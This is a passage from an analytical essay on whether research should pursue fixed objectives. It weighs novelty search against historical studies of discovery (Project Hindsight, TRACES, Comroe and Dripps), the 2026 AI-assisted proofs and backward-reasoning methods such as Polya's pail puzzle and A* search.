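But an idea that "opens up new possibilities" is one that will lead to others, so judging it interesting requires a prediction as well as knowledge of past ideas. This is hard to reconcile with step 1, which is supposed to explain why people fail to recognise stepping stones. If experts can sense which results will lead to further discoveries, it is not obvious why they could never sense which results will lead to a particular one.

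It is probably easier to foresee that something will be useful than to foresee what it will lead to. Someone in 1910 might have seen that a device for controlling electric current would have many uses without foreseeing the computer. If so, researchers can judge what is interesting without a fixed goal, but they are still judging value, and people's goals often shape that judgement. A cancer researcher may find an obscure result about cell division interesting because it might bear on cancer. The goal then affects which stepping stones survive, even though nobody has measured how close they are to a cure.

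The answer also limits step 5, as Picbreeder's record did, because people who can tell only that a result will lead somewhere cannot choose where. Stanley accepts this on The Jim Rutt Show, where he sees no reason to think that doing whatever is interesting will solve a problem chosen beforehand, such as getting into graduate school. Step 5 is therefore plausible only as a claim about the total number of great discoveries.

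### Goals for a field and goals for a person

Stanley and Lehman's evidence bears mainly on the conclusion that a whole field should not share a single objective. This is easy to confuse with the conclusion that no individual in the field should have an objective.

The 2011 chapter attributes progress in mathematics, art and technology partly to "diverse and conflicting individual objectives". Lehman and Stanley say these activities lack a single goal for the whole of society, and they say much the same of Picbreeder. The book also acknowledges that people may come to such a system with personal objectives, and that the system has no unified objective because theirs differ.

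The book proposes that almost nobody invents the prerequisites of a major invention with that invention in mind. Even if that is true, most of those prerequisites could still have come from people pursuing other goals. Fleming, for example, invented the vacuum tube to detect wireless signals better, without computers in mind. If nobody had objectives, there might be fewer stepping stones.

Suppose a funder can choose among 50 lines of research, one of which will supply a stepping stone the field needs. The funder can fully support five lines or give all 50 a tenth as much. Full support gives the right line a 60% chance of success, and a tenth of the money gives it a 20% chance.

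| Strategy | Chance of getting the stepping stone |
|---|---|
| Support all 50 lines a little | 20% |
| Fully support five lines chosen at random | 6% |
| Fully support five lines, with a 50% chance that they include the right one | 30% |

Concentrating the money is better than spreading it only if the funder includes the right line more than a third of the time. A funder choosing at random would include it a tenth of the time, and one following a misleading objective would do so less often. This result also depends on a small grant achieving a lot. If a tenth of the money bought only a tenth of the success, supporting every line would give a 6% chance of success, and any judgement better than chance would favour concentration. The case for variety is therefore stronger in fields where exploratory work is cheap and nobody can predict well. Rutt similarly says that novelty search suits problems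 where people can run many inexpensive experiments in parallel.

The book also argues that individuals should give up ambitious objectives. Stanley and Lehman reject the compromise of keeping a distant goal while staying open-minded, because they think open-mindedness cannot correct for a goal that leads in the wrong direction. Their evidence is mostly stories about careers and companies. Nintendo, for example, started in 1889 by selling playing cards. It later tried taxis, instant rice and short-stay hotels, then turned to toys after its extendable toy hand became a hit. The book also cites a study in which nearly two thirds of adults attributed some part of their career choice to chance.

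These examples support changing goals when something better turns up. Nintendo was presumably trying to make money throughout, and the authors praise high achievers for being willing to abandon their original objectives, so those people must have had objectives to begin with. The survey has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people who followed chance opportunities did better than those who stuck to a plan. A person can also owe part of a career to luck while working hard towards a goal.

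Individuals also bear risks that a field can spread across many researchers. Stanley accepts that following one's interests may lead nowhere, and that it suits people who are secure enough to absorb failure. A field with 1,000 researchers can benefit even if 990 of them fail, provided the other ten make important discoveries. That is little comfort to most of the 990, and it doesn't show that any one of them chose well.

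### Older arguments about planning science

Scientists and philosophers were arguing about whether to plan research long before novelty search. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal argued for planning. He thought that poor organisation wasted much of Britain's scientific effort, and that society should direct research towards human welfare. He wanted flexible plans that scientists would help draw up and would revise as results came in, with room for fundamental research. He did not expect planners to foresee discoveries. He also observed that industry and the military already influenced what scientists worked on, so refusing to plan would not leave science undirected.

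Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was one of Bernal's main opponents. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compares scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes some of the pieces away and works alone, they will get almost nowhere, but if they work in sight of one another, each can respond whenever somebody else fits a piece. A supervisor who directed every move would reduce the group to what one mind could manage. Polanyi also recalls a radio programme in January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for the theory of relativity.

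Polanyi's argument resembles Stanley and Lehman's but rests on different grounds. He argues that knowledge of what to try next is scattered among many people and that no central authority can gather it, which doesn't require stepping stones to look unlike their results. His scientists each choose a problem and try to solve it. They also rely on shared standards of plausibility and importance to decide which work deserves support, whereas Stanley and Lehman worry more about what such agreement excludes.

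The helpers in Polanyi's jigsaw analogy share an objective, since they all want to complete the same picture, but nobody assigns them their moves. Stanley's story about the scientists of 1850 combines a shared objective with a central plan, though these are separate choices. Polanyi thought that science as a whole should follow its own problems and opposed steering it towards practical ends, but his analogy still leaves room for a group with a common goal whose members find their own ways to contribute.

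In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argues that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can scientifically predict that growth. This is partly a matter of logic, since if people could know the content of tomorrow's discovery today, they would already have made it. A plan that depends on a discovery therefore cannot specify what the discovery will be, which is a firmer reason to doubt detailed research plans than lack of resemblance.

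Popper's argument does not rule out stating what a discovery would have to achieve. Radio engineers could look for a better detector before they knew it would be a vacuum tube. Popper held that science begins with problems, and problems give individual scientists something to aim at. Unpredictability also does not favour novelty over any other guide, since it is equally hard to predict what a search for novelty will find.

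Neither Polanyi nor Popper fully answers Bernal's worry that scientists left to themselves may neglect a problem that society badly needs to solve. Stanley admits that following interesting ideas may never solve a chosen problem, which makes the worry more pressing. Polanyi replied that practical benefits arise unpredictably from science that pursues its own questions, and that steering research towards those benefits would damage the science that produces them. Historians can try to count how often benefits have arisen in that way and how often they have come from research directed at a practical goal.

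## What the history of discovery shows about setting goals

In the 1960s and 1970s, three groups in the United States tried to settle this question by counting. Each traced successful technologies or treatments back to the research they depended on and recorded whether the researchers had a practical aim.

### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense wanted to know whether the research it paid for had improved its weapons. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including ballistic missiles, torpedoes, sea mines and a cargo aircraft, for ideas that an earlier system with much the same job had lacked. They traced each idea back to "events", short periods of work in which somebody had an idea and showed that it was feasible. They looked only at work done since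 the Second World War and documented 710 events.

In their 1967 summary in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson called research directed if the researcher started from a stated problem and reported back to whoever had posed it. Research was undirected if the researcher started by observing a phenomenon and reported to other scientists. In 61% of the 710 events, the researchers were trying to meet the needs of a specific system, and in another 27% they had a more general technical requirement in mind. The remaining 12% covered commercial products, basic research and unclear cases. Undirected science supplied only 0.3% of events, or about two.

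These figures don't necessarily contradict Stanley and Lehman's proposal that almost nobody invents the prerequisites of a major invention with that invention in mind, because an event counted as directed whichever system the researchers were working on, and more than 80% of events proved useful in more than one weapon. The Navaho missile is the clearest example of work on one weapon benefiting others. The Air Force cancelled it in 1957, before it entered service, but the teams found it an exceptionally rich source of technology for other systems. Navaho's engineers had a definite goal, but their results mattered mainly to people with other goals. This fits much better with the claim that a field needs many different objectives than with the claim that individuals should have none.

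Another finding supports Stanley and Lehman's proposals on funding. Many important scientific contributions came from people who were not recognised experts. When the teams looked into some of these cases, they found that the researcher's peers had disagreed sharply about the approach, and that the researcher had left the group and found money elsewhere. They concluded that every field should have several independent sources of funding.

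### Why TRACES reached the opposite conclusion

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, commissioned a reply from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, known as TRACES, appeared in 1968 and covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules by trapping them in frozen gas.

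TRACES called research "non-mission" if the researchers wanted to understand something and had no particular application in mind. About 70% of the events it traced were non-mission research, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The history of ferrites, for example, starts with work on crystal chemistry in 1895 and runs through ceramics, telecommunications and the theory of magnetism before their first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

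Hindsight looked back only about 20 years, which is the usual explanation for the disagreement but can only be part of it. The limit did matter, because some 70% of the non-mission events in TRACES were more than 20 years older than the innovation they led to. But suppose TRACES had recorded 100 events, 70 of them non-mission. A 20-year limit would have removed about 49 of those and left 21. Even if it had removed none of the other 30, non-mission research would still have supplied 21 of 51 events, or about 41%, compared with 0.3% in Hindsight.

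The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference between Hindsight and TRACES. Hindsight compared each weapon with its predecessor, so it did not count any science that both relied on. TRACES chose new kinds of products and stopped counting once each had appeared, so it left out later improvements, which engineers usually make with a definite purpose.

The two studies also defined their categories differently. Hindsight classed developing a new material as technology, whereas a TRACES team could count it as non-mission research if nobody had planned a specific use for it. Each TRACES team made these decisions for itself. Both studies reached conclusions that suited the agency that paid for them, and the coding rules were loose enough to allow this.

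Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, complained that Hindsight gave every event equal weight. The transistor, which changed the design of almost every later weapon, could count for no more than a minor improvement to a component. In 1979 the economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg also objected that a "recognised need" explains very little, because people have unmet needs all the time. Armies had much the same need for a guided missile in 1900 as in 1950, but by 1950 engineers knew how to build one.

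Despite Hindsight's headline figure, Sherwin and Isenson wrote that its results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over periods of 50 years or more. They thought such science reached engineers mostly as established theory, through textbooks, handbooks and university courses, so a count of recent events would miss its contribution. The final report adds that people who only wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier would probably not have invented the transistor without any knowledge of wave mechanics.

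### Heart and lung medicine

The third study had the most influence on medical funding. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, American medical researchers, published it in *Science* in 1976. They asked specialists to vote on the most important advances in treating heart and lung disease, and chose the top ten, among them open-heart surgery. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, an article on how to judge the benefits of animal research, reports that Comroe and Dripps examined about 2,500 publications. From these they picked 529 key articles.

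The study classified each article in two ways. An article was clinically oriented if its authors showed any interest in diagnosing, treating, preventing or explaining a disease. It was basic if they tried to find the mechanism behind what they observed, rather than only describing or measuring it. By these definitions, 41% of the key articles were not clinically oriented and 62% were basic. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) notes that many people took the 62% as a reason to fund laboratory science.

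The 41% of articles that lacked a clinical interest is a more relevant figure here than the 62% that were basic, because basic research in this sense can have a practical goal. At least 21% of the articles, and so at least a third of the basic ones, must have been both basic and clinically oriented. Most of the key articles, 59%, came from people with some interest in disease, though not necessarily the disease their work eventually helped to treat.

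Even these figures are uncertain. Richard Smith, a medical editor, called the study "unscientific", partly because it did not explain how the authors had combined the votes. Speaking of Research's *In Defense of "The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science"* (2010) replies that the missing details are minor and that others could fill them in. But Grant, Green and Mason tried to replicate the work in 2003 and, in *From bedside to bench*, judged it "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

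The same researchers then traced five advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, using data about published papers instead of expert readings. In *Basic research and health* (2003), they report that between 2% and 21% of the underlying research was basic. But they looked back about 17 years, so the result may share Hindsight's weakness. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* cites a later study that traced two recent drugs, one for cancer and one for cystic fibrosis. The most influential papers behind the two drugs numbered 433 and 355, and each set spanned more than 45 years.

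### What tracing backward leaves out

The main flaw in these studies is that they all start from successes, so they leave out the research that led nowhere. Better coding would not fix this. Suppose historians trace 100 stepping stones and find 70 came from undirected projects and 30 from directed ones. They still could not tell how well either kind of research performs without knowing how many projects of each kind there were.

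| | Undirected | Directed |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones traced | 70 | 30 |
| If funders supported | 7,000 projects | 1,000 projects |
| Success rate | 1% | 3% |
| If funders supported | 1,000 projects | 3,000 projects |
| Success rate | 7% | 1% |

A history that covers only successful discoveries is compatible with directed research being three times as productive as undirected research, or a seventh as productive. Using such a history to judge which kind of research is more productive is an example of survivorship bias.

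Hindsight came closest to correcting for it. Over most of the period, the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and industry and other agencies spent roughly $6 billion. The department therefore provided about 63% of the money but directly funded some 85% of the new knowledge the weapons used. This comparison between funders does not separate directed from undirected work. It also counts only uses in weapons, which most civilian researchers were not trying to improve.

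The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledges that the teams studied only successes and had no control group. Part of the difficulty in studying failures was deciding what counts as one. Navaho, for example, failed as a missile, but the research behind it could hardly be called a failure.

Stanley and Lehman's historical examples are biased toward successes. We remember the vacuum tube and the melted chocolate bar because they led to the computer and the microwave oven. Nobody has counted the odd observations that researchers found interesting, pursued for years and eventually dropped. Histories of great planned projects have the same flaw, because they leave out abandoned plans.

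### A comparison with a control group

One way round the problem is to pick researchers before anyone knows how their work will turn out. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso came close to this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They studied 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, appointed as investigators in the mid-1990s. Their control group was 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied on ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. They weighted this group so that its earlier record resembled that of the Hughes investigators.

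The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds a scientist for five years, lets them change direction, and is fairly lenient at the first review. A standard NIH grant funds a project for three to five years, with aims the applicant has set out beforehand, and is hard to renew if the project fails.

After their appointment, the Hughes investigators published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have under NIH funding, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful paper from before the appointment. More successes together with more failures is what one would expect from people taking bigger risks, and the topics of their papers also moved further from their earlier work.

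This is better evidence than any of the tracing studies, because it includes the failures. But it tests the effect of long horizons and tolerance of failure, and provides little evidence about working without a goal. The Hughes investigators were free to choose and revise their goals, and many of them were presumably trying to solve a particular problem throughout. The appointment also brought prestige and generous funding, which may account for some of the difference. The study supports giving good scientists time and letting them change their minds, but its results are consistent with the view that ambitious goals are essential.

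### Goals that people named and reached

Stanley and Lehman respond to planned successes such as the Moon landing by arguing that the goal was only a stepping stone away. To test that claim, we need to know what already existed when people set each goal. It also matters whether they could check that they had succeeded, because a project with an unclear finish can go wrong without anyone noticing.

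Much of what Apollo needed already existed in 1961. Its planners could draw on a decade of missile development, including failed projects such as the Navaho missile. The rocket that carried Alan Shepard on America's first human spaceflight, three weeks before Kennedy's speech to Congress, had an engine descended from Navaho's. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory that designed Apollo's guidance system had already worked on guidance for the Polaris missile. NASA still had to learn how to join two spacecraft in orbit and land one on the Moon, but it could practise many of the steps separately. It would also be easy to tell whether the astronauts had landed and come home.

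The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA within 15 years. Frederick Sanger had published a workable method in 1977, and automatic sequencing machines had been on sale since the late 1980s. The main obstacle was cost, and the planners were betting that it would fall. In 1998 they aimed for 25 cents a letter, and by 2003 the cost was below 9 cents. That year they announced that they had finished, having read 99% of the gene-containing part of the genome with 99.99% accuracy. Other researchers filled in the last 8% or so of the whole genome in 2022.

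In the Human Genome Project, closeness to the goal of sequencing the genome was a good guide. Every stretch of DNA that a laboratory read left less to do, and the faster machines that would finish the job also looked like progress at the time. The project's supporters also expected the sequence to transform medicine, but they had no comparable way to measure how close that was.

The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test, because experts had failed for decades to solve the problems. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in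 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, they did about 100 years of continuous work in total.

Some of the stepping stones already existed. In 2019 Tarek Elgindi had proved that infinite speeds can develop in a simpler set of fluid equations, from starting conditions that were not perfectly smooth. A dispute over credit leaves it unclear how much else the agents had to find. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people had already found the most important stepping stone, and the agents did the remaining work. In November he and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, also with a great deal of help from AI, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

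AI systems also settled other old questions that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and says that if a polynomial map scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map must undo it. The AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao notes that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

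Success in mathematics is unusually easy to check. A computer can confirm each step of a formal proof, so a searcher can try a huge number of ideas and discard the wrong ones. Alignment researchers have no test this reliable. Even a proof checker, though, doesn't measure how close a failed attempt came. These results therefore show that people and machines can reach a distant goal without a reliable measure of progress when they can recognise success. They don't show which kind of search works best, since the agents may have reasoned backward from the theorem, explored whatever looked promising, or done both.

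### Goals that stalled

In January 1971 President Nixon called for the same kind of concentrated effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. Doctors have since learned to cure most cases of a few cancers, including childhood leukaemia, but the overall age-adjusted death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has fallen by about a third since then, largely because fewer people smoke.

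The most important stepping stones were missing in 1971. In 1976, Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene carried by a chicken virus had come from the chicken's own normal DNA. This helped to establish that damage to a cell's own genes can make it cancerous. The government meanwhile spent heavily on a programme to find viruses that cause human cancer. Like Navaho, the programme mostly produced stepping stones to something else. It had little success with the common cancers, but its techniques later helped researchers to identify HIV.

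Progress was also hard to measure. A common measure is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis. Suppose a man develops a tumour that will kill him at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they find it when he is 67, he dies within five years of diagnosis. If a screening test finds it when he is 63, he counts as a five-year survivor, although he still dies at 70. A health service could steadily improve its five-year survival rate this way without saving anyone, so the rate is a good real example of a deceptive objective.

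Two World Health Organization campaigns show how much the details of a problem affect whether a goal can be reached. The WHO set out to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up on doing so worldwide in 1969. It stepped up its effort to eradicate smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Both campaigns started with an effective tool, the insecticide DDT for malaria and a vaccine for smallpox. But mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT, and many people carry malaria without symptoms, so health workers could not easily tell whether they had cleared an area. Smallpox has no animal host, and nearly everyone who caught it had a visible rash.

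In 1955 malaria eradication did not seem to need a scientific discovery. This is a problem for judging how near a goal is by asking experts whether it needs new knowledge. Project Hindsight found similar mistakes. The Defense Department had gone ahead with at least three of its systems, the Bullpup missile, the Lance missile and the C-141 aircraft, after being wrongly assured that the necessary science and technology already existed. About 41% of the events behind Lance took place after development had begun.

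All three systems eventually worked despite the mistake. The engineers found what was missing along the way, and they knew enough about the problem to recognise it. Nixon's advisers made a larger mistake, because nobody in 1971 knew what kind of knowledge a general cure would require. Asking experts is probably still useful, but a confident answer should count for less when the experts cannot say how they would deal with the most likely setbacks.

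These examples don't show how often ambitious goals succeed, because they are the famous ones. A list of goals drawn up beforehand would be a better sample. The Clay institute's seven problems are a short list of this kind, and mathematicians and AI systems have solved at least three of them in 26 years. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems were both solved in the autumn of 2026 with the help of AI. That is a high success rate for goals this difficult, but the institute chose problems with exact statements, which may be easier to solve than vaguer goals of equal importance are to achieve.

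The list also gives some support to Stanley and Lehman. In 2000, a mathematician trying to solve the Navier–Stokes problem would have had little reason to work on machine translation. Yet work on translation led to the transformer, the basis of the language models that AI agents now run on. Once people with other goals had built the tool, a direct attempt on the problem took less than four days.

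## Reasoning backward from a goal compared with climbing towards it

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had a fixed goal and no reliable way to tell how close a failed attempt had come. The second step of Stanley and Lehman's argument is that anyone who pursues an objective keeps the intermediate results that most resemble it. That describes a fitness function well, but people who want to prove a theorem usually work backward. They ask what would imply the theorem, then what would imply that, and they keep whatever the next step needs, even if it looks little like the goal.

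### Six quarts of water

Mathematicians have taught backchaining for a long time. Polya's *How to solve it* (1945) takes its description of the method from Pappus, a Greek mathematician of late antiquity. The solver assumes the problem is solved, reasons back to something already known, and then carries out the steps in reverse order.

Polya's example is a puzzle. How can someone fetch exactly six quarts of water from a river with only a nine-quart pail and a four-quart pail, neither of which has markings? Most people fill and pour, get nowhere and start again. Polya reasons backward:

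1. Six quarts will remain in the large pail if someone fills it and pours out exactly three.
2. To pour out exactly three, the small pail must have room for only three, so it must already hold one.
3. The small pail will hold one quart if the large pail held one and someone poured it across.
4. The large pail will hold one quart if someone fills it and pours off four quarts twice.

Anyone can do the fourth step. The table lists the stages of the solution in forward order and scores each one by how far the amount in the large pail is from six quarts.

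| Move | Large pail | Small pail | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Fill the large pail | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Fill the small pail from the large | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Empty the small pail | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Fill the small pail from the large | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Empty the small pail | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Pour the large pail into the small | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Fill the large pail | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Fill the small pail from the large | 6 | 4 | 0 |

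Selecting by this score reaches five quarts in two moves and then can't improve. Every further move either leaves the large pail at five quarts or changes it to nine, one or none, which all score worse. One quart in the small pail, which the solution depends on, scores as badly as two empty pails. Selecting by a score that counts the water in both pails gets stuck as well. The objective is deceptive under either measure, yet backward reasoning finds the necessary step from the arithmetic 9 − (4 − 1) = 6.

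Polya admits that few people see the second step without hesitating. He suggests that the last step may come from having played around with the pails earlier and remembering how to end up with one quart. So even this tidy example may need a stepping stone that the solver found without a particular goal in mind, although the solver needed backward reasoning to see its use.

He also describes an experiment with animals that closely resembles the hard maze. Food lies on the far side of a fence that forms three sides of a rectangle. A dog may scratch at the fence for a while before it runs round the end, whereas a hen runs back and forth and may reach the food only by accident. Polya thinks people have the same difficulty "in going away from the goal". He had noticed the problem that Lehman and Stanley later built into their maze, but he recommended reasoning backward from the goal to solve it.

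### Means-ends analysis

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built a related method, means-ends analysis, into an early AI program described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them and looks for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation can't be used yet, the program sets a subgoal of making it usable and applies the same method to that subgoal.

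A trace on the reference page *General Problem Solver* shows the program rewriting one logical formula as another. Near the end, it has to turn "(P or Q) and R" into "(Q or P) and R". It finds that the left-hand parts differ, sets the subgoal of applying a rule that swaps the two sides of an "or", and finishes. Earlier, the program drops a subgoal that is no easier than one it already has.

Means-ends analysis combines backchaining with ranking by closeness, since it prefers operations that reduce the difference from the goal. This preference can mislead the solver. With five quarts in the large pail, the solver is one quart short, so the natural subgoal is to get one quart into the small pail and add it. But every move leaves at least one pail full or empty, so the large pail can't hold five quarts while the small one holds one. The solver has to give up the five quarts, even though they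 look like most of the answer.

Newell, Shaw and Simon regarded creative thinking as a kind of problem solving, and advised problem-solvers whose usual methods had failed to "try something counter-intuitive" (quoted in *From Something Old to Something New*, Sanches de Oliveira's 2022 review of theories of scientific creativity). They evidently saw no conflict between having a goal and taking steps that seem to lead away from it.

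### What searching from both ends saves

Reasoning backward from the goal can also make a search much shorter when it is combined with searching forward. Suppose a solution takes six steps, with ten options at each step. An unguided forward search may have to examine 1,000,000 paths, and so may a backward search if each situation has ten possible predecessors. Searching three steps from each end produces only 1,000 paths in each direction. If the same situation turns up in both sets, the two halves join into a solution after about 2,000 paths in all.

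Searching from both ends still saves work even if working backward is harder than working forward. With 100 possible predecessors for each situation, the searcher can go four steps forward and two back, which gives 10,000 paths from each end. The total of 20,000 is one-fiftieth of the number of paths in a search that only goes forward.

Bidirectional search works forward from the start and backward from the goal. *On Parallel External-Memory Bidirectional Search* (2024) tests it on the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs, and on the 15-puzzle, which has sliding tiles. An earlier analysis had suggested that bidirectional search would examine more positions than a one-way search whenever the one-way search examined most of its positions in the first half of the route. The one-way search did so in 19 of 20 Towers of Hanoi puzzles and in all the 15-puzzles that used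 one type of distance estimate. Bidirectional search still examined fewer positions in all these cases.

The program also has to detect when the two searches meet. It can look up exact matches quickly, but some methods estimate the distance from each position on one side to every position on the other. With 1,000 positions on each side, that takes a million estimates. *Front-to-Attractors* (2026) reports that these methods often examine fewer positions but run significantly slower because of the extra estimates, and proposes comparing each position with a few representative ones instead.

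### Conditions for working backward

Reasoning backward requires an exact description of the goal, because the search starts there. The searcher must also be able to work out the steps in reverse, but doesn't have to be able to physically undo them. For example, a driver planning a route backward through one-way streets only needs to know which streets lead into each one.

Reversing a step can go wrong even on paper. Stewart Math's *Focus on Problem Solving 8* works backward from the equation |2x − |3x + 1|| = 1, where the vertical bars mean "ignore the minus sign", and arrives at three possible answers, 0, −2 and −2/5. But putting −2 back into the equation gives 9 instead of 1. The false answer appeared because one step relied on 3x + 1 not being negative, which is untrue when x is −2. Backward reasoning produces candidates, and someone still has to check that each one leads to the goal.

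Chess meets both conditions. Checkmate has an exact definition, and a program can list the positions one move before it. By working backward from checkmate, computers have solved the endings with up to seven pieces on the board. Backchaining found these wins even though some take more than 500 moves, most of which don't look like progress even to strong players. But nobody has solved the full game this way, because it has far too many positions.

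Most research problems are also less fully specified than chess. *How to solve mathematical problems* separates formal problems, such as puzzles and proofs, from personal problems, in which people often can't specify exactly what they want. It counts some practical problems, such as building a bridge, as formal if people specify them fully enough. Whether people can reason backward from a scientific goal may therefore depend on how much work they have already put into defining it.

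### The maze with a map

Anyone with a map of the hard maze could solve it in a few seconds by tracing a route back from the exit. A computer could do it with A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. For each place it has found, A* adds the distance travelled from the start to an estimate of the distance left, and it explores the place with the lowest total first. *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025) defines a sound, or admissible, estimate as one that never exceeds the true distance:

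h(s) ≤ c(s, goal) for every place s

where h is the estimate and c is the length of the shortest route. Straight-line distance meets this condition, because no route can be shorter than a straight line.

The fitness function that trapped the robots also used straight-line distance. Suppose a dead end lies 8 units from the start along a passage and 2 units from the exit, so its total is 10. A turning onto the open route lies 4 units from the start and 9 from the exit, so its total is 13. A* explores the dead end first, then goes back to the turning, which it has kept on a list. Selection by fitness would have eliminated a robot that stopped at the turning. A misleading measure does little harm to a search that keeps the alternatives, which is also why MAP-Elites copes with deceptive objectives.

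But the maze stood for deceptive problems in general, and, as Lehman and Stanley point out, the program was searching for a neural network rather than a path. To use A* on networks, someone would need an estimate of how many changes separate a given network from one that works. The robot's distance from the exit is a poor guide to that number. The program also mutated networks blindly, altering connections without predicting the effects. The commenter who suggested A* in the forum review of the book thought that finding a good estimate was probably a useful strategy in general. It probably is, but finding one may be most of the work of solving a hard problem.

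Lehman and Stanley defend the experiment in their reply, but they don't show that scientists are in the same position as the program. An engineer who understood the robot could backchain in the space of networks by reasoning that the robot must not stop at walls, so it must turn when something is close ahead, and the forward rangefinder should therefore influence the steering. Lehman and Stanley object to designing the stepping stones by hand partly because the detailed knowledge this requires "conflicts with the aspiration of machine learning". Doing without such knowledge is a fair aim for a learning algorithm, but scientists have no reason to ignore what they know.

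### Where the chain breaks

Backward reasoning stops when nobody can say what the preceding step would have to be. Babbage worked out in the 1830s that his mechanical computer needed one part to store numbers and another to operate on them. He might also have concluded that he needed faster parts, but reasoning backward from that requirement would not have led him to the vacuum tube, because nobody yet knew that electrons existed. The calculation with ten options per step assumes that someone can list all ten. If the right option is missing from the list, a search from either end will fail, however few options it has to check.

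A planner can easily hide a gap like this by assuming that something will fill it. The chain then looks complete, and everything that depends on the assumption can be worked out in detail, but the plan is still no more likely to succeed than the assumption is to be true.

Backward reasoning can also start from the wrong description of the goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon observed that some problems are so vague that formulating them is part of the task. For centuries, many inventors took human flight to mean beating a pair of wings, so they tried to work out how a person or a machine could flap hard enough. Around 1800, the English engineer George Cayley instead described flight as a fixed wing holding the machine up while something else pushed it forward. This split flight into separate problems, so he could start on the wing without waiting for an engine. The inventors who wanted to flap may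 have reasoned just as carefully, but their description of the goal led them to the wrong requirements.

### How much scientists can foresee

If scientists usually can't see which steps lead anywhere, they are more like the mutating program than the engineer. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument, proposing that creative thought depends on "blind variation and selective retention". *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* lists the three things his theory requires: a way of producing variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving and reproducing the ones selected. On this view, people who make more attempts, and more varied ones, are more likely to produce something new that works.

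In a passage quoted in *Evolution, creativity, intelligence, and madness*, Campbell also held that creative achievements go beyond what anyone could have deduced from existing knowledge. If he is right, reasoning backward from that knowledge could not produce them on its own.

Attempts are blind when their order has nothing to do with which one will work, so they need not be random. Trying every setting of a combination lock in numerical order is systematic but still blind. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, defines blindness more precisely using three quantities: how likely a person is to come up with an idea, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. He concludes that creativity falls as foresight, which he calls sightedness, rises.

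We can learn less about science from this conclusion than it seems. It depends on counting an idea as less creative if the person already knew it would work, so some of the result follows from the definition, as it did with "deceptive". A researcher who correctly worked out every step to a cure would score low on creativity, even though the cure would be just as useful to patients. The theory needs separate evidence about how often scientists know in advance which ideas will be useful.

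Critics of the idea that discovery is blind think people often know something about where to look. Sanches de Oliveira describes the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that scientific discoveries are never entirely blind, even when luck plays a part. Galileo may not have intended to find the moons of Jupiter, but he had improved the telescope and pointed it at the planet on purpose. *The Predictive Creative Mind* reports another objection, that completely undirected variation would be too inefficient for the complex, poorly defined problems on which people need new ideas. According to *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought*, the debate has largely settled on a compromise, in which human creativity is partly directed. *What affords being creative?* describes this partial direction as a feel for which region is likely to contain a solution, without knowing what the solution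 is.

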